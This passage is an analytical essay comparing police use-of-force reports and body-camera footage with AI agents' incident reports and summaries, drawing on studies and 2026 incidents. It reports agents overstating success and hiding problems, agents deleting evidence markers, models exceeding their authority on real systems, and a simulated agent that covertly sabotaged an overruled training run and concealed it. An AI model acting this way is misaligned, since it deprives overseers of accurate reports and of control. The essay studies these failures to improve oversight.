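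Most of these causes could affect AI agents too. An agent may not recognise that overwriting a file counts as deleting it, may finish a long task without anything prompting it to report the incident, or may have learned in training to leave out bad news. An AI company can separate these causes much more easily than a police department can, because it can repeat the same incident. It could run the deleted-table case a thousand times with a vague definition of a consequential action and a thousand times with a precise one, then do the same with and without a form that opens automatically. To look for something like self-protection, it could vary whether the agent made the mistake or found it already made. If agents reliably reported the mistakes they found but omitted their own, confusion about the definition or the length of the task would not explain the difference.

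### The national count

National data are even more limited. After police killed Eric Garner and Michael Brown in 2014, the public and members of Congress asked how often such incidents happened. Garner and colleagues recall that the answer was "We don't know". The FBI's national data collection was meant to help, but it covers only the most serious force. Agencies take part voluntarily and report on their own officers, according to a memo by Barnett-Ryan (2018), an FBI survey statistician.

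The national figures can therefore omit force in two ways. Some agencies may send no data, and others may send an incomplete count because their officers did not report all the force they used. Getting more agencies to join would help with only the first problem. If the participating agencies accounted for 80% of all force, and their officers reported 80% of what they used, the national count would include 64% of all force.

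A 2021 study in *The Lancet* estimated that official statistics missed 55.5% of deaths from police violence in the United States between 1980 and 2018. The study compared the official figures with databases built largely from news reports, including Fatal Encounters. The official figures came from death certificates, which coroners and medical examiners complete, so an officer's failure to file a force report cannot directly explain the gap. One explanation is that a certificate can describe the fatal injury without mentioning the police. A record written by someone other than the officer can therefore still be incomplete if the writer isn't asked whether the police were involved.

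### When the number of reports falls

The number of police force reports depends on how often officers use force and what share of those incidents they report. New Orleans recorded 604 force incidents in 2017 and 441 in 2018, a fall of 27%, according to the New Orleans Independent Police Monitor's *2018 Annual Report*. If officers reported 90% of incidents in both years, their use of force also fell by 27%. But the count would have fallen by the same amount if they used force equally often in both years and reported 90% of incidents in 2017 but only 66% in 2018.

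The monitor also gave figures for individual uses of force, which can number several in one incident. These fell from 1,574 in 2017 to 1,123 in 2018, or from about 2.6 to 2.5 per incident, so officers were not simply grouping the same amount of force into fewer incidents. But an officer who fails to report an incident also leaves out the uses of force within it, so both counts would also fall if reporting got worse. Longer comparisons are even harder because New Orleans took its figures for 2015 and earlier from paper reports instead of digital records. Between 2015 and 2016, when the source changed, the number of incidents fell while the number of uses rose.

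Distinguishing a drop in force from a drop in reporting requires estimating the reporting rate in both years, using a second source that includes incidents whether or not an officer reported them. The simplest such source is a random sample of arrests with video. Reviewers watch the footage, note each arrest in which an officer used force, and only then check for a report. About 46 arrests with force from each year would usually be enough to distinguish a reporting rate of 90% from one of 66%. But if officers used force in one arrest out of 20, reviewers would have to watch more than 900 arrests from each year to find 46.

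Auditors can save time by choosing arrests in which force is likely. The Oakland Police Department did this in 2021, when it inspected a sample of arrests, nearly half of which involved charges such as resisting or battering an officer. For its later audit of type 32 force, the department drew 40 incidents from those that officers had already reported, so that audit, like Boulder's, could not find unreported incidents. Choosing arrests by charge can also miss incidents, because officers may use force on people whom they never charge with resisting or never arrest.

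Complaints and hospital records take less work to review than video, but they can rise or fall even when the use of force doesn't change. People may complain less because they have lost faith in the complaints board, and hospital records cover only force that causes an injury. If complaints, injuries and force reports all fall together, it becomes more likely that officers are using less force. If reports fall by a quarter while injuries stay the same, the department should suspect that officers are leaving more force unreported.

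The same ambiguity would arise if an AI company installed a new model and its agents filed 27% fewer incident reports. The new model might be causing fewer incidents, or it might be reporting fewer of them. The company has an advantage over the police because it can use its logs to count deletions, purchases and messages before and after the change. It could also take a random sample of sessions from each period and have reviewers look for consequential actions before they see whether the agent reported any. The sample would have to come from all sessions, including those in which the agent filed nothing.

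## Where police reports and video disagree

Officers also file reports that are wrong. In autumn 2025, journalists, protesters and clergy sued the US government over the force that immigration officers had used against them in and around Chicago. Sara Ellis, the federal judge in the case, had the officers' use-of-force reports and hours of footage from their body cameras. Her *Opinion and Order* (2025), dated November 20, compares the two, clash by clash. She found the government's evidence "simply not credible".

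Ellis made these findings early in the case, before any full trial. An appeals court had temporarily blocked her order restricting the officers' use of force, according to *Federal judge's report shares details on use of force* (Kawash and Nuñez, 2025). But Ellis cites each clip by file name and minute, so anyone with the footage can check her comparisons.

### The Chicago reports

On the evening of September 19, officers came out of an immigration facility in Broadview, a Chicago suburb, and used tear gas and pepper balls on the crowd outside. Their reports said that "angry rioters" had blocked the way and thrown rocks, fireworks and bottles at them without provocation. The officers' own cameras show protesters standing on the far side of the street. Seconds after the gate opens, officers start throwing explosive devices and firing tear gas, and some of them cheer. Somebody then throws two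 fireworks and a water bottle back. The reports were right that fireworks and a bottle were thrown, but they reversed the order of events, presenting a response to the officers' force as the reason for it.

A week later an officer wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" before officers used force. The video shows the protesters simply standing there, at least 30 feet away. In the Albany Park neighbourhood, officers reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video shows officers taking a protester's bike and tossing it aside after they had used tear gas. In Brighton Park, an incident report described four hours of assaults with vehicles, bottles and traffic cones. The footage in evidence shows a mostly peaceful crowd and two bottles thrown after officers had used tear gas.

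The footage did support some of what officers wrote. For example, it shows protesters linking arms in front of a vehicle and a man sitting on its hood. Ellis also accepted that officers had sometimes dealt with aggressive drivers. But she found that even the clips the government chose to help its case undermined it.

Senior officials repeated the reports' account. In a memo, a deputy commander wrote that every use of force on September 19 was within policy. The official in charge of the border agency's part in the operation based much of his sworn declaration on the force reports, and he could not recall how much footage he had watched or which events it showed. As a result, the evidence before a judge included misstatements that a few minutes of video would have exposed.

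In a footnote, Ellis describes body camera footage of an officer giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to compile the narrative for a report. If officers write reports this way, she wrote, it further undermines their credibility and may explain why the reports are inaccurate. The footnote describes only one officer and does not link the footage to any of the contradicted reports. The explanation is plausible, though, because a model that expands one sentence into a full narrative has to draw the rest from the images or from what such reports usually contain, and use-of-force reports usually describe someone resisting.

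### Five kinds of error

Suppose an officer shoves a man outside a bar. The man throws a bottle, which misses, and the officer pepper-sprays him. The officer's report could go wrong in several ways.

| Error | What the report says |
|---|---|
| None | I shoved the man. He threw a bottle at me, which missed, and I used pepper spray. |
| Left out | The man threw a bottle at me, which missed, and I used pepper spray. |
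| Softened | I guided the man back. He threw a bottle at me, which missed, and I used pepper spray. |
| Reordered | The man threw a bottle at me, which missed. I shoved him and used pepper spray. |
| Invented | The man punched me and threw a bottle, which missed. I shoved him and used pepper spray. |
| Honestly misremembered | The man threw a bottle at me, which missed. I shoved him and used pepper spray. |

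The report that leaves out the shove contains no false sentences, so a reviewer has nothing to question unless the shove appears in another record. The softened report is hard to call false because "guided" is vague. One Chicago report said officers had given a fleeing man a "controlled escort to the ground", which could mean anything from a steadying arm to a tackle. Reordering is easier to prove if a single recording shows both the shove and the bottle. An invented punch can be harder to disprove because it could have happened off camera.

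The last row repeats the reordered report word for word because an honest mistake can produce the same report as a lie. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, who study police evidence at VU Amsterdam, say that stress, expectations, divided attention and colleagues' accounts can alter what an officer remembers. An officer may sincerely remember a suspect refusing to cooperate when the footage shows him cooperating.

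A large set of reports can give some evidence about whether errors were intentional. Random errors should sometimes make the officer look worse, but the Chicago errors described above all make the officers look better. However, the judge who listed them was weighing claims of excessive force and had little reason to list errors that made officers look worse. Honest errors can also tend to favor officers, because an officer who expects a riot may be more likely to remember one.

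Questioning a report's author doesn't always establish what happened either. The government said a rock had hit Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who became the public face of the operation, before he threw tear gas in the Little Village neighbourhood. Under oath, Bovino conceded that this rock came afterwards but said another had almost hit him first. He kept to this account after lawyers showed him video with no such rock, and withdrew it only in his third and final session of testimony. He said he had been mistaken, but Ellis concluded that he had lied.

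### How footage changes an account

Watching the video corrects many honest errors, but it can also bias an account towards what the camera caught. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, found both effects in an experiment with 97 students. Each student played a police officer in virtual reality and witnessed a theft in a bar, while a simulated chest camera recorded a narrower view. A week later, half of the students wrote a statement from memory and half did not. Half of each group then watched their own footage, while the others watched part of a nature documentary. Afterwards, everyone wrote a statement or revised their earlier one.

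The students who watched their footage gave about 45 correct details on average, compared with 29 for the others. About 98% of the details given by those who watched were correct, compared with 90% for the others.

Students who watched their footage reported slightly fewer things that they had seen but the camera had missed. These made up 8% of the correct details from students who did not watch their footage and 4% from those who did. Much of that drop arises because the second group wrote more, so the number of such details fell only from about 2.3 (8% of 29) to about 1.8 (4% of 45). The students who wrote first and then watched provide better evidence, because their edits are visible. On average they added 10.5 correct details, but they also deleted 2.3 correct ones and only 0.7 incorrect ones. The correct details they deleted tended to be ones the camera had missed. The numbers varied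 so widely that a few students probably did most of the deleting.

Writing first therefore preserved those details in the first statement but did not protect them in the final one, so it is useful only if someone keeps the first statement.

Police officers benefited from footage too. In *To watch or not to watch*, a 2021 field experiment by Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and Hildebrandt, about 100 Dutch officers worked in pairs to arrest a somewhat aggressive suspect in a training exercise. Shortly afterwards each wrote a report, some before watching the footage and some after. Those who wrote first could revise their reports after watching, and the revised reports were significantly more accurate and complete than the originals. This comparison shows that footage helps, but not that writing first leads to a better final report than watching first.

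Neither experiment put anyone at risk of discipline or a lawsuit, so they reveal little about how people use footage when they have something to hide.

A false report can also distort how other people remember the video. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) studied people who saw body-camera footage along with an officer's account of it. According to Discover, they found that falsified reports could lead people to remember things that never happened. A supervisor who reads the report before watching the video may be influenced in the same way. It would be safer to watch the video and note what happens before reading the report.

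### Write first or watch first

Most of the 50 largest US police departments gave officers unrestricted access to their footage, according to data that Adams and colleagues cite. The main argument for this is accuracy. LVPPA's *Why Patrol Officers Should Watch Their BWC Videos*, published by a police association, points out that stress blurs details and mixes up sequences. An officer's honest report that gets the order of events wrong could mislead a prosecutor or harm an innocent person, and watching a few minutes of video might prevent that.

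Officers also fear that any mismatch will make them look like liars. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) tested how the public reacts to mismatches, not how accurate officers' reports are. In the first of two experiments, 1,372 people read an invented report by an officer who shot a man in the leg because he believed the man had a knife. Participants who were told that the knife was not visible on the footage trusted the report less than those told that it was, and more of them would have found the officer guilty (46% against 18%).

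Part of that gap may come from how people judged the shooting itself, not the report. If the footage shows no knife, the man may have been unarmed, which makes the shooting harder to justify even if the officer was honest. In the second experiment, 208 people watched real but ambiguous footage of an officer hitting a man with a baton. Being told of a mismatch again lowered their trust in the report but had no clear effect on whether they wanted to punish the officer.

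The participants preferred officers to write their reports before watching the video. In the first experiment, they rated that order 6.1 out of 7 for reasonableness, against 4.2 for watching first. But the order made no detectable difference to how much they trusted the report. Officers therefore have a good reason to prefer watching first, since they can avoid a damaging mismatch without losing much trust.

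The main argument for having officers write their reports before watching the video is that it preserves independent evidence. Pezdek (2023) argues in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers* that the officer's perspective and the footage are two sources, and that only one remains once the officer has watched the footage. The officer's perspective has legal weight in the United States, where courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. If an officer mistook a phone for a gun, the court needs to know what the officer believed at that moment, which a report revised to match the video may no longer record.

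Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017) proposes "clean reporting", in which officers first write from memory, then add to their account after watching the video. Upturn also argues that unrestricted viewing makes reports less accurate. Adams and colleagues later found that viewing made reports more accurate, at least for students with no reason to lie, so there is a stronger case for writing first to keep reports independent of the video than to make them accurate.

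Whether an officer writes the report before or after watching the video probably matters most when the officer is dishonest. An officer who has already seen the video knows what the camera missed and can lie about that. Writing first makes this harder, because the officer must commit to a story without knowing whether the video will contradict it. An officer who never switched the camera on runs little risk of being contradicted either way.

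Some proposals would bar officers from watching video before giving a statement about force but let them watch it before many other reports, as McCarty explains in Police1. This distinction makes sense if a report's purpose determines whether the officer watches the video or gives an account first. Recruits' views in Deck, Porter and colleagues' *Police recruits’ perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* (2025) similarly suggest that footage helps to produce a full account of events but can contaminate an account meant to show what the officer remembered.

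For use-of-force reports, having officers write before they watch the video and make corrections afterward looks like the better policy. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo recommend that officers keep the original report and mark each change with the timestamp of the footage that prompted it. This takes extra time, and the public may mistake the honest errors it reveals for lies. But it lets a department use the video to correct the report without losing the officer's first account.

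### Reports drafted from the soundtrack

Draft One, software from the body-camera maker Axon, generates draft police reports from the camera's audio. A report produced this way is no longer independent evidence, because it comes from the recording it is supposed to corroborate.

The Brighton Park footage shows how a report drafted from audio could go wrong. Officers shove a protester to the ground, detain him, let him go and then tackle him again. A few minutes later, a colleague asks the officer wearing the camera about the use of force, saying he wants to keep them all from getting sued. The officer replies that the protester assaulted him, which Ellis found to be false. Software working from the audio would have had the officer's spoken claim of assault but not the video of the shoves that came first. There is no indication that anyone used Draft One here, but the clip contains the kind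 of statement it would turn into prose.

Drafting software also keeps officers from writing their own account first, because they start with a draft already on the screen. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that one such program, Draft One, did not keep its original draft. Nobody could later tell whether the software or the officer had written a given passage, so an officer caught in a false statement could blame the software.

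Anderson and colleagues worry that people will see these reports as more neutral than they are. The only independent, peer-reviewed test they knew of measured writing speed and found that the software saved no time. A department that still wants the software could have officers record their own short account before they see the draft, then keep that account, the draft and the signed report.

### What the camera misses

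A chest camera points away from the person wearing it. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* analysed 393 police videos from YouTube and found that the officer wearing the camera was visible 37% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the officer in dashboard-camera videos. People who watched body-camera footage also judged the officer to have acted with less intent. A supervisor who checks a force report only against the officer's own camera may therefore be too lenient.

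Video can mislead even when the camera points the right way. Police and Security News' *Video Doesn't Lie?* explains that compression can lose a punch between two frames, making the other person's response look unprovoked. A wide-angle lens can also make someone less than ten feet away look 20 feet away. That lens effect would not justify the report about the "increasingly hostile" protesters in Broadview, though, because the report itself put the crowd 30 to 40 feet away.

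Missing audio can matter as much as missing video. The first two minutes of one Broadview clip have no audio, so Ellis could not tell whether officers had warned the protesters. An immigration official testified that surveillance footage showed officers giving a pastor several commands before they shot him with pepper balls, but the footage the government produced had no sound.

Sometimes there is no video. Some officers at Broadview did not wear cameras because colleagues had warned them that the crowd might grab their equipment. In October 2025 Ellis ordered officers who had cameras, and the training to use them, to switch them on during enforcement, with some exemptions. But even when a camera is on, a hand or a jacket may cover the lens, and in New York officers often started recording late or stopped early.

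Viewers can also disagree about what clear footage shows. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo describe a study in which university students and police recruits watched the same shooting and reached very different conclusions about what happened and whether it was justified. Computer analysis can search far more footage than people can, but it can't recover events the camera didn't record.

An event missing from one officer's video may therefore still have happened. Ellis had stronger evidence because she often had several views of the same scene, including video from other officers' cameras, a helicopter and the people suing.

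### With or without the log

A company could let an AI agent see the log while writing its incident report, or withhold it. The log would help the agent get the facts right, such as the 48,210 rows it deleted at 14:07. But if the agent only copies the log, its report adds nothing, and their agreement is no evidence of honesty. The log also shows the agent what a checker will be able to see. An agent that had learned to make its work look successful might admit everything in the log and soften the rest, such as what the developer had allowed.

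Keeping the record from an AI agent is harder than keeping it from a police officer, because the results of tool calls normally stay in the agent's context and give it much of the log before it starts to write. In a long session, the software may replace the early steps with a summary to save space. The agent might then get a time or a sequence wrong for much the same reason an officer with a faulty memory would.

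The software can, however, control when the agent writes. Requiring the agent to complete a form before a risky command would make it pause and record what it believed at the time. In the deleted-table case, it might have written "clearing test rows from staging, as the developer asked". By 14:09 the agent had evidence that this was wrong, and a report written at 14:36 might omit the mistaken belief. The earlier entry would help a reviewer tell whether the agent had confused two databases or knowingly changed live data.

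After an incident, the agent could write its full account from its context, then receive the log and add corrections, each tied to a particular log entry. If software automatically fills in parts of the form, such as row counts, it should hide those fields until the agent has submitted its own account, so that the agent doesn't see the log's version first. The extra step would add little work, since an agent can write both the account and the corrections in seconds.

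Researchers could also measure the drawbacks of each order by rerunning the same incident, giving the agent the log before it writes its report in half the runs and only afterwards in the other half. Reviewers would then count the errors in each set of reports and the true, relevant facts it includes that are missing from the log.

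## How agents' reports compare with their logs

Most measurements so far concern final summaries, which agents write whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nobody required the agents in these studies to file incident reports, so the results mainly show what agents volunteer. The results come mostly from coding tasks, where researchers can compare the agent's account with a detailed log.

### What final summaries leave out

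To find that summaries refer to only about one action in eleven, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich split each summary into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one log entry. They defined omission as the share of the log that no claim refers to:

Omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to ÷ all log entries)

The deleted-table log has five entries. Here is how three possible summaries of that session would score.

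| Final summary | Entries it refers to | Omission | Changes to live data it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The test data is gone and the staging database is ready to use." | 14:36 | 80% | 0 of 2 |
| "I checked the database name, listed the backups and cleared the test data." | 14:09, 14:12, 14:36 | 40% | 0 of 2 |
| "I emptied the live customer table by mistake and restored most of it. The test data is now gone." | 14:07, 14:31, 14:36 | 40% | 2 of 2 |

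The second and third summaries have the same omission score because the formula gives a harmless check the same weight as the deletion of 48,210 rows. Only the third would alert the developer to the lost customer records, so the last column matters far more for oversight than the omission score.

A summary can hardly avoid omitting most of the log. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims. Even if each claim referred to a different action, the summary would omit 93% of the log, close to the actual median of 95%. A summary that mentioned all 59 would be as long as the log. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so high omission is a weak warning sign.

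Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each summary to a model and asked it to list the types of action the summary implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The lists scored an average of 0.20 out of 1 against the real logs, hence the claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log. But a low score here is also mostly a result of brevity, because the score is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists. A model that listed one correct action for each of four claims would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59 actions.

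Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to testing whether readers miss things they need to know. They had agents work on 37 real software issues in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risk. A model then used the full record to write questions about topics such as failed attempts, decisions and risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% correctly, but one that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly.

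In one case, the agent had worked out that changing a password could, for some types of user account, cause a server error on the person's other devices instead of logging them out, but it did not explain this in its progress reports. Some questions were less important, but the gap was nearly as large (55% against 91%) for those that two models had both rated as relevant to a supervisor.

Brevity explains only part of this gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, readers' scores rose by about eight points. Often the original report had mentioned the subject without enough detail to answer the question. Two human annotators estimated that such cases made up 55% and 59% of the gap, more than cases where the report never mentioned the subject. Adding evidence to a report helped readers, but adding only a mention of the subject did not.

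This supports the use of fixed fields in incident reports. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues added an extra summary to the existing reports and tested readers on questions they could not answer from the reports alone. Readers scored 3% with an ordinary summary, 28% with a structured one, and 60% with one aimed at the categories of information that reports most often lacked. The structured and targeted summaries were two to nearly four times as long as the ordinary one, but readers still scored 11% with a targeted summary of roughly ordinary length. Models wrote, answered and marked all the questions, so we don't yet know whether human supervisors would benefit as much.

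### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and their summary can describe the plan instead of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by converting the plan, the log and the summary into sequences of action types. They calculated the share of the summary's actions that appear in the same order in the plan, then subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log.

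Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports in its summary that it edited and tested the file. Both reported actions are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the drift score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative score would mean the summary was closer to the log than to the plan.

The median score across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so summaries were not generally closer to the plan than to the work. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, and after the largest departures, summaries tended to be closer to the plan.

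The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything the summary shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the score cannot be above zero. The software also classified plans and summaries by their wording but log entries by the tool used, which could make plans and summaries look more alike than they are. The result at the other extreme, where the agent dropped its plan, is more informative because the formula does not force the summary to resemble that plan.

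The pattern would be worrying in an incident report because consequential actions often depart from the plan. In the deleted-table case, the agent meant to clear the test data and eventually did. The summary "the test data is gone and the staging database is ready to use" fits that plan but leaves out the 29 minutes in between.

### Claims the record does not support

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports in which agents described their work to developers, and checked individual claims against the record. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. Claims that the record could not settle did not count, so the true share in this sample could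 be higher.

To see what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers used a different set, consisting of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test result, made up 13%, faulty technical explanations 12%, and work credited to the wrong file or version 8%. Some claims fit more than one category. The set includes only errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so errors that are hard to spot are probably underrepresented.

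Many of the overstatements accompanied real work. One agent that was supposed to repair a database with missing tables added setup code and announced that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user discovered this only when the same errors returned after a restart. Another agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but the check had run on the previous version. A supervisor who saw the passing check might well have believed the claim.

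Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give starker examples. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files, and another claimed to have submitted a code change for review when its log contained no such step. They suggest these agents may have believed what they wrote.

A separate analysis of 8,600 coding sessions in 2026 found severe overselling in only 1.8% of them. Overselling meant giving a user the impression that work was more complete or better checked than the evidence supported. This figure is lower than 37% mostly because the analysis counted only severe cases. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as hiding an irreversible deletion, or involved flagrant conduct, such as inventing a test result. Mistakes that the agent had some basis for did not count as flagrant, and a model judging the session had to answer "no" if the transcript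 left room for doubt. A second model then argued against each severe finding.

For example, one agent told a user that a to-do list had 14 items when it had 10. That claim is unfaithful by the first definition, but it is not severe. The sessions also contained more text than the single reports, which gave agents more chances to oversell, so the stricter threshold must have lowered the figure a great deal.

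If an AI company ran a million sessions a day and these rates held, about 18,000 sessions would contain severe overselling, and about 370,000 would end in a report with at least one claim that a careful reader should not accept. The company could plausibly investigate the 18,000 with software and some staff, but it would need to prevent most of the errors in the 370,000.

Neither definition handles omissions well. The literally true summary of the deleted-table session would pass a check for false statements. The analysis of 8,600 sessions in principle covered summaries that assert success while leaving out errors, but its researchers found these omissions harder to detect because doing so required checking the whole transcript. An agent that learned only to avoid false statements could do so by writing less.

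The studies also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because three of them drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. These are the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the study by Yang, He and colleagues, and the analysis of 8,600 sessions, which also included the researchers' own sessions. Developers contributed to SWE-chat by opting into a particular logging tool and working in public code repositories. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If these developers give their agents unusual tasks or check them more closely than most, all three results could be biased in the same direction.

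In *AgentSWE*, a study from outside that collection, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents and compared the coding agents' final reports with the record. In 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving an existing one, the record contradicted the coding agent's claim to have completed something. Both rates are about 15%, between the other two figures, which makes sense because this count includes false claims of completion but not lesser errors.

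All nine reports that the logs contradicted had claimed success, and the logs contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents' admissions of failure need less checking than their claims of success.

### Destructive commands and security problems

An agent that leaves out most of its routine actions might still mention the ones that matter. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their command logs for 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, with 18 runs each. Parikh counted the runs in which an agent ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, claimed that tests passed without running any, or edited files but said almost nothing about it. Google's Gemini CLI did at least one of these things in five of its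 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

These results are more encouraging than the omission figures, but they don't include a separate rate for unmentioned destructive commands. With only 18 runs, a perfect score is also compatible with a true fault rate of around 15%. Another of Parikh's results suggests that the surrounding software affects disclosure. When a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in a different program. A company therefore can't assume that a model that reports well in one program will do so in another.

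Agents did much worse in a security test by Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing an untrusted file, whose code could run without the agent intending it. The code was harmless and only left a marker. It ran in 62 of 90 trials across 15 models, and a monitor outside the agent's control recorded each time it ran.

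Agents mentioned the security problem in the final report in only 13 of those 62 trials. In 46 of the 62, they had written something during the work that showed they were aware of a risk. So in at least 33 trials, an agent noticed a possible security problem, the code ran, and the agent left the problem out of its final report.

Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the problem wrongly denied that the code had run. In one of those trials, it had run 19 times. Agents also deleted or overwrote the marker in ten trials, so someone inspecting the folder afterwards could have concluded that nothing had happened.

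The agents may have suspected a test, and each model had only six trials, so the 13 in 62 result is weak evidence about any particular model or about ordinary use. But it bears directly on a reporting duty, because the agents often had the relevant information and did not pass it on.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogued 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 25 involved both deception and overreach, in which the agent knowingly exceeded its task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

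The catalogue collects notable cases, so it can't be used to calculate rates. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. That number probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish as well as its models' conduct. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR graded severity by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the cases within each grade, although seven of the cases came from its own system card.

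These categories record where METR got each case, not who first noticed it, so the catalogue can't show how often an agent's own account revealed an incident. Some incidents that companies and governments disclosed later in the year provide better clues.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's log review covered more than 141,000 transcripts.

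In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so the police probably did not alert Anthropic. Fortune reported that the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay suggests that someone found the tip by reviewing the records later. If the agent had filed an incident report when it submitted the tip, Anthropic could have contacted the police in July.

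In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported another incident. It said that during a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer, who was outside the test, could have noticed before anyone opened a log, because the code and the pressure were aimed at them.

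Companies are also starting to search their logs routinely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors detected that models had exploited several mistakes in the setup of the test environments, though none of these compromised outside systems. Anthropic has also added software that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

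These cases show that serious actions can go unnoticed for weeks when nobody is looking and the agent has no duty to report. They aren't evidence that agents rarely admit mistakes, because a mistake that an agent promptly reported to its user might never have become a public incident.

### Ignorance, compression or concealment

When an agent leaves something out of its report, it may not have known about it, may have dropped it to keep the summary short, or may have hidden it. A better monitor can help an agent that doesn't know what it did, and a dedicated field can help one that summarises too briefly, but neither is enough for an agent that hides things. The final summary can look identical in all three cases, so a reviewer needs other evidence to tell which one happened.

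| Evidence | Ignorance | Compression | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent had seen before it wrote | No sign of the problem | The problem, among many other details | The problem |
| Its answer to a specific question | It cannot supply the fact | It supplies the fact | It may deny the fact or admit it reluctantly |
| Its report when it has more space | The fact is still missing | The fact appears | The fact may still be missing |
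| Omissions over many runs | Facts the agent never saw are missing | Minor facts are missing most often | Bad news is missing more often than equally important good news |

The log can often show whether an agent knew about its mistake when it wrote its report. If the deleted-table agent had written its summary at 14:08, before it checked the database name, it could honestly have reported that it had cleared the test data. Even after the check, it might have failed to recognise the mistake, so a reviewer should also look at its reasoning and what it did next. Restoring the table at 14:31 would make little sense unless the agent had understood that it had deleted live data.

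In at least 33 of the 49 security test trials with no disclosure in the final report, the agents' own remarks show at least some awareness of the risk. The remarks do not prove that the agents knew the code had run, since it could run without an explicit instruction, so the three false denials may have been sincere. Similarly, an agent that deletes a marker file may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and the deletion alone does not show which.

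An agent can also know that an action is harmful without applying that knowledge when it acts. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A reporting rule that relied on the agent to recognise a consequential action in the moment might therefore have failed here.

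*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of concealment. In a simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company and objected to a planned experiment that would remove certain concepts from a model during training. After the project lead overruled it, the agent secretly replaced a file so that the training would run normally but remove nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether to mention the change in its summary and decided not to. It then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully".

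The agent considered this fact and decided to leave it out, even though it was more important than anything in the summary, so brevity can't explain the omission. The agent's written reasoning matches its actions here, though such reasoning can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario.

Most models were more open. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of its 20 runs, and the remaining ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Many of them interfered with the experiment without permission, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs, but they told the team. Such agents still need controls on what they can do, but a supervisor who read their reports would know what had happened.

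Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and refined this one against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the 20 runs, though not the one described here, Gemini's output also included a remark that the model might be in a test.

### What agents disclose when asked

In the same simulation, the project lead followed up by asking specifically whether the run had used the approved file, whether the summary had left out any local changes, and whether the team could treat the run as the one it had reviewed. The agent admitted that it had replaced the file and said the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

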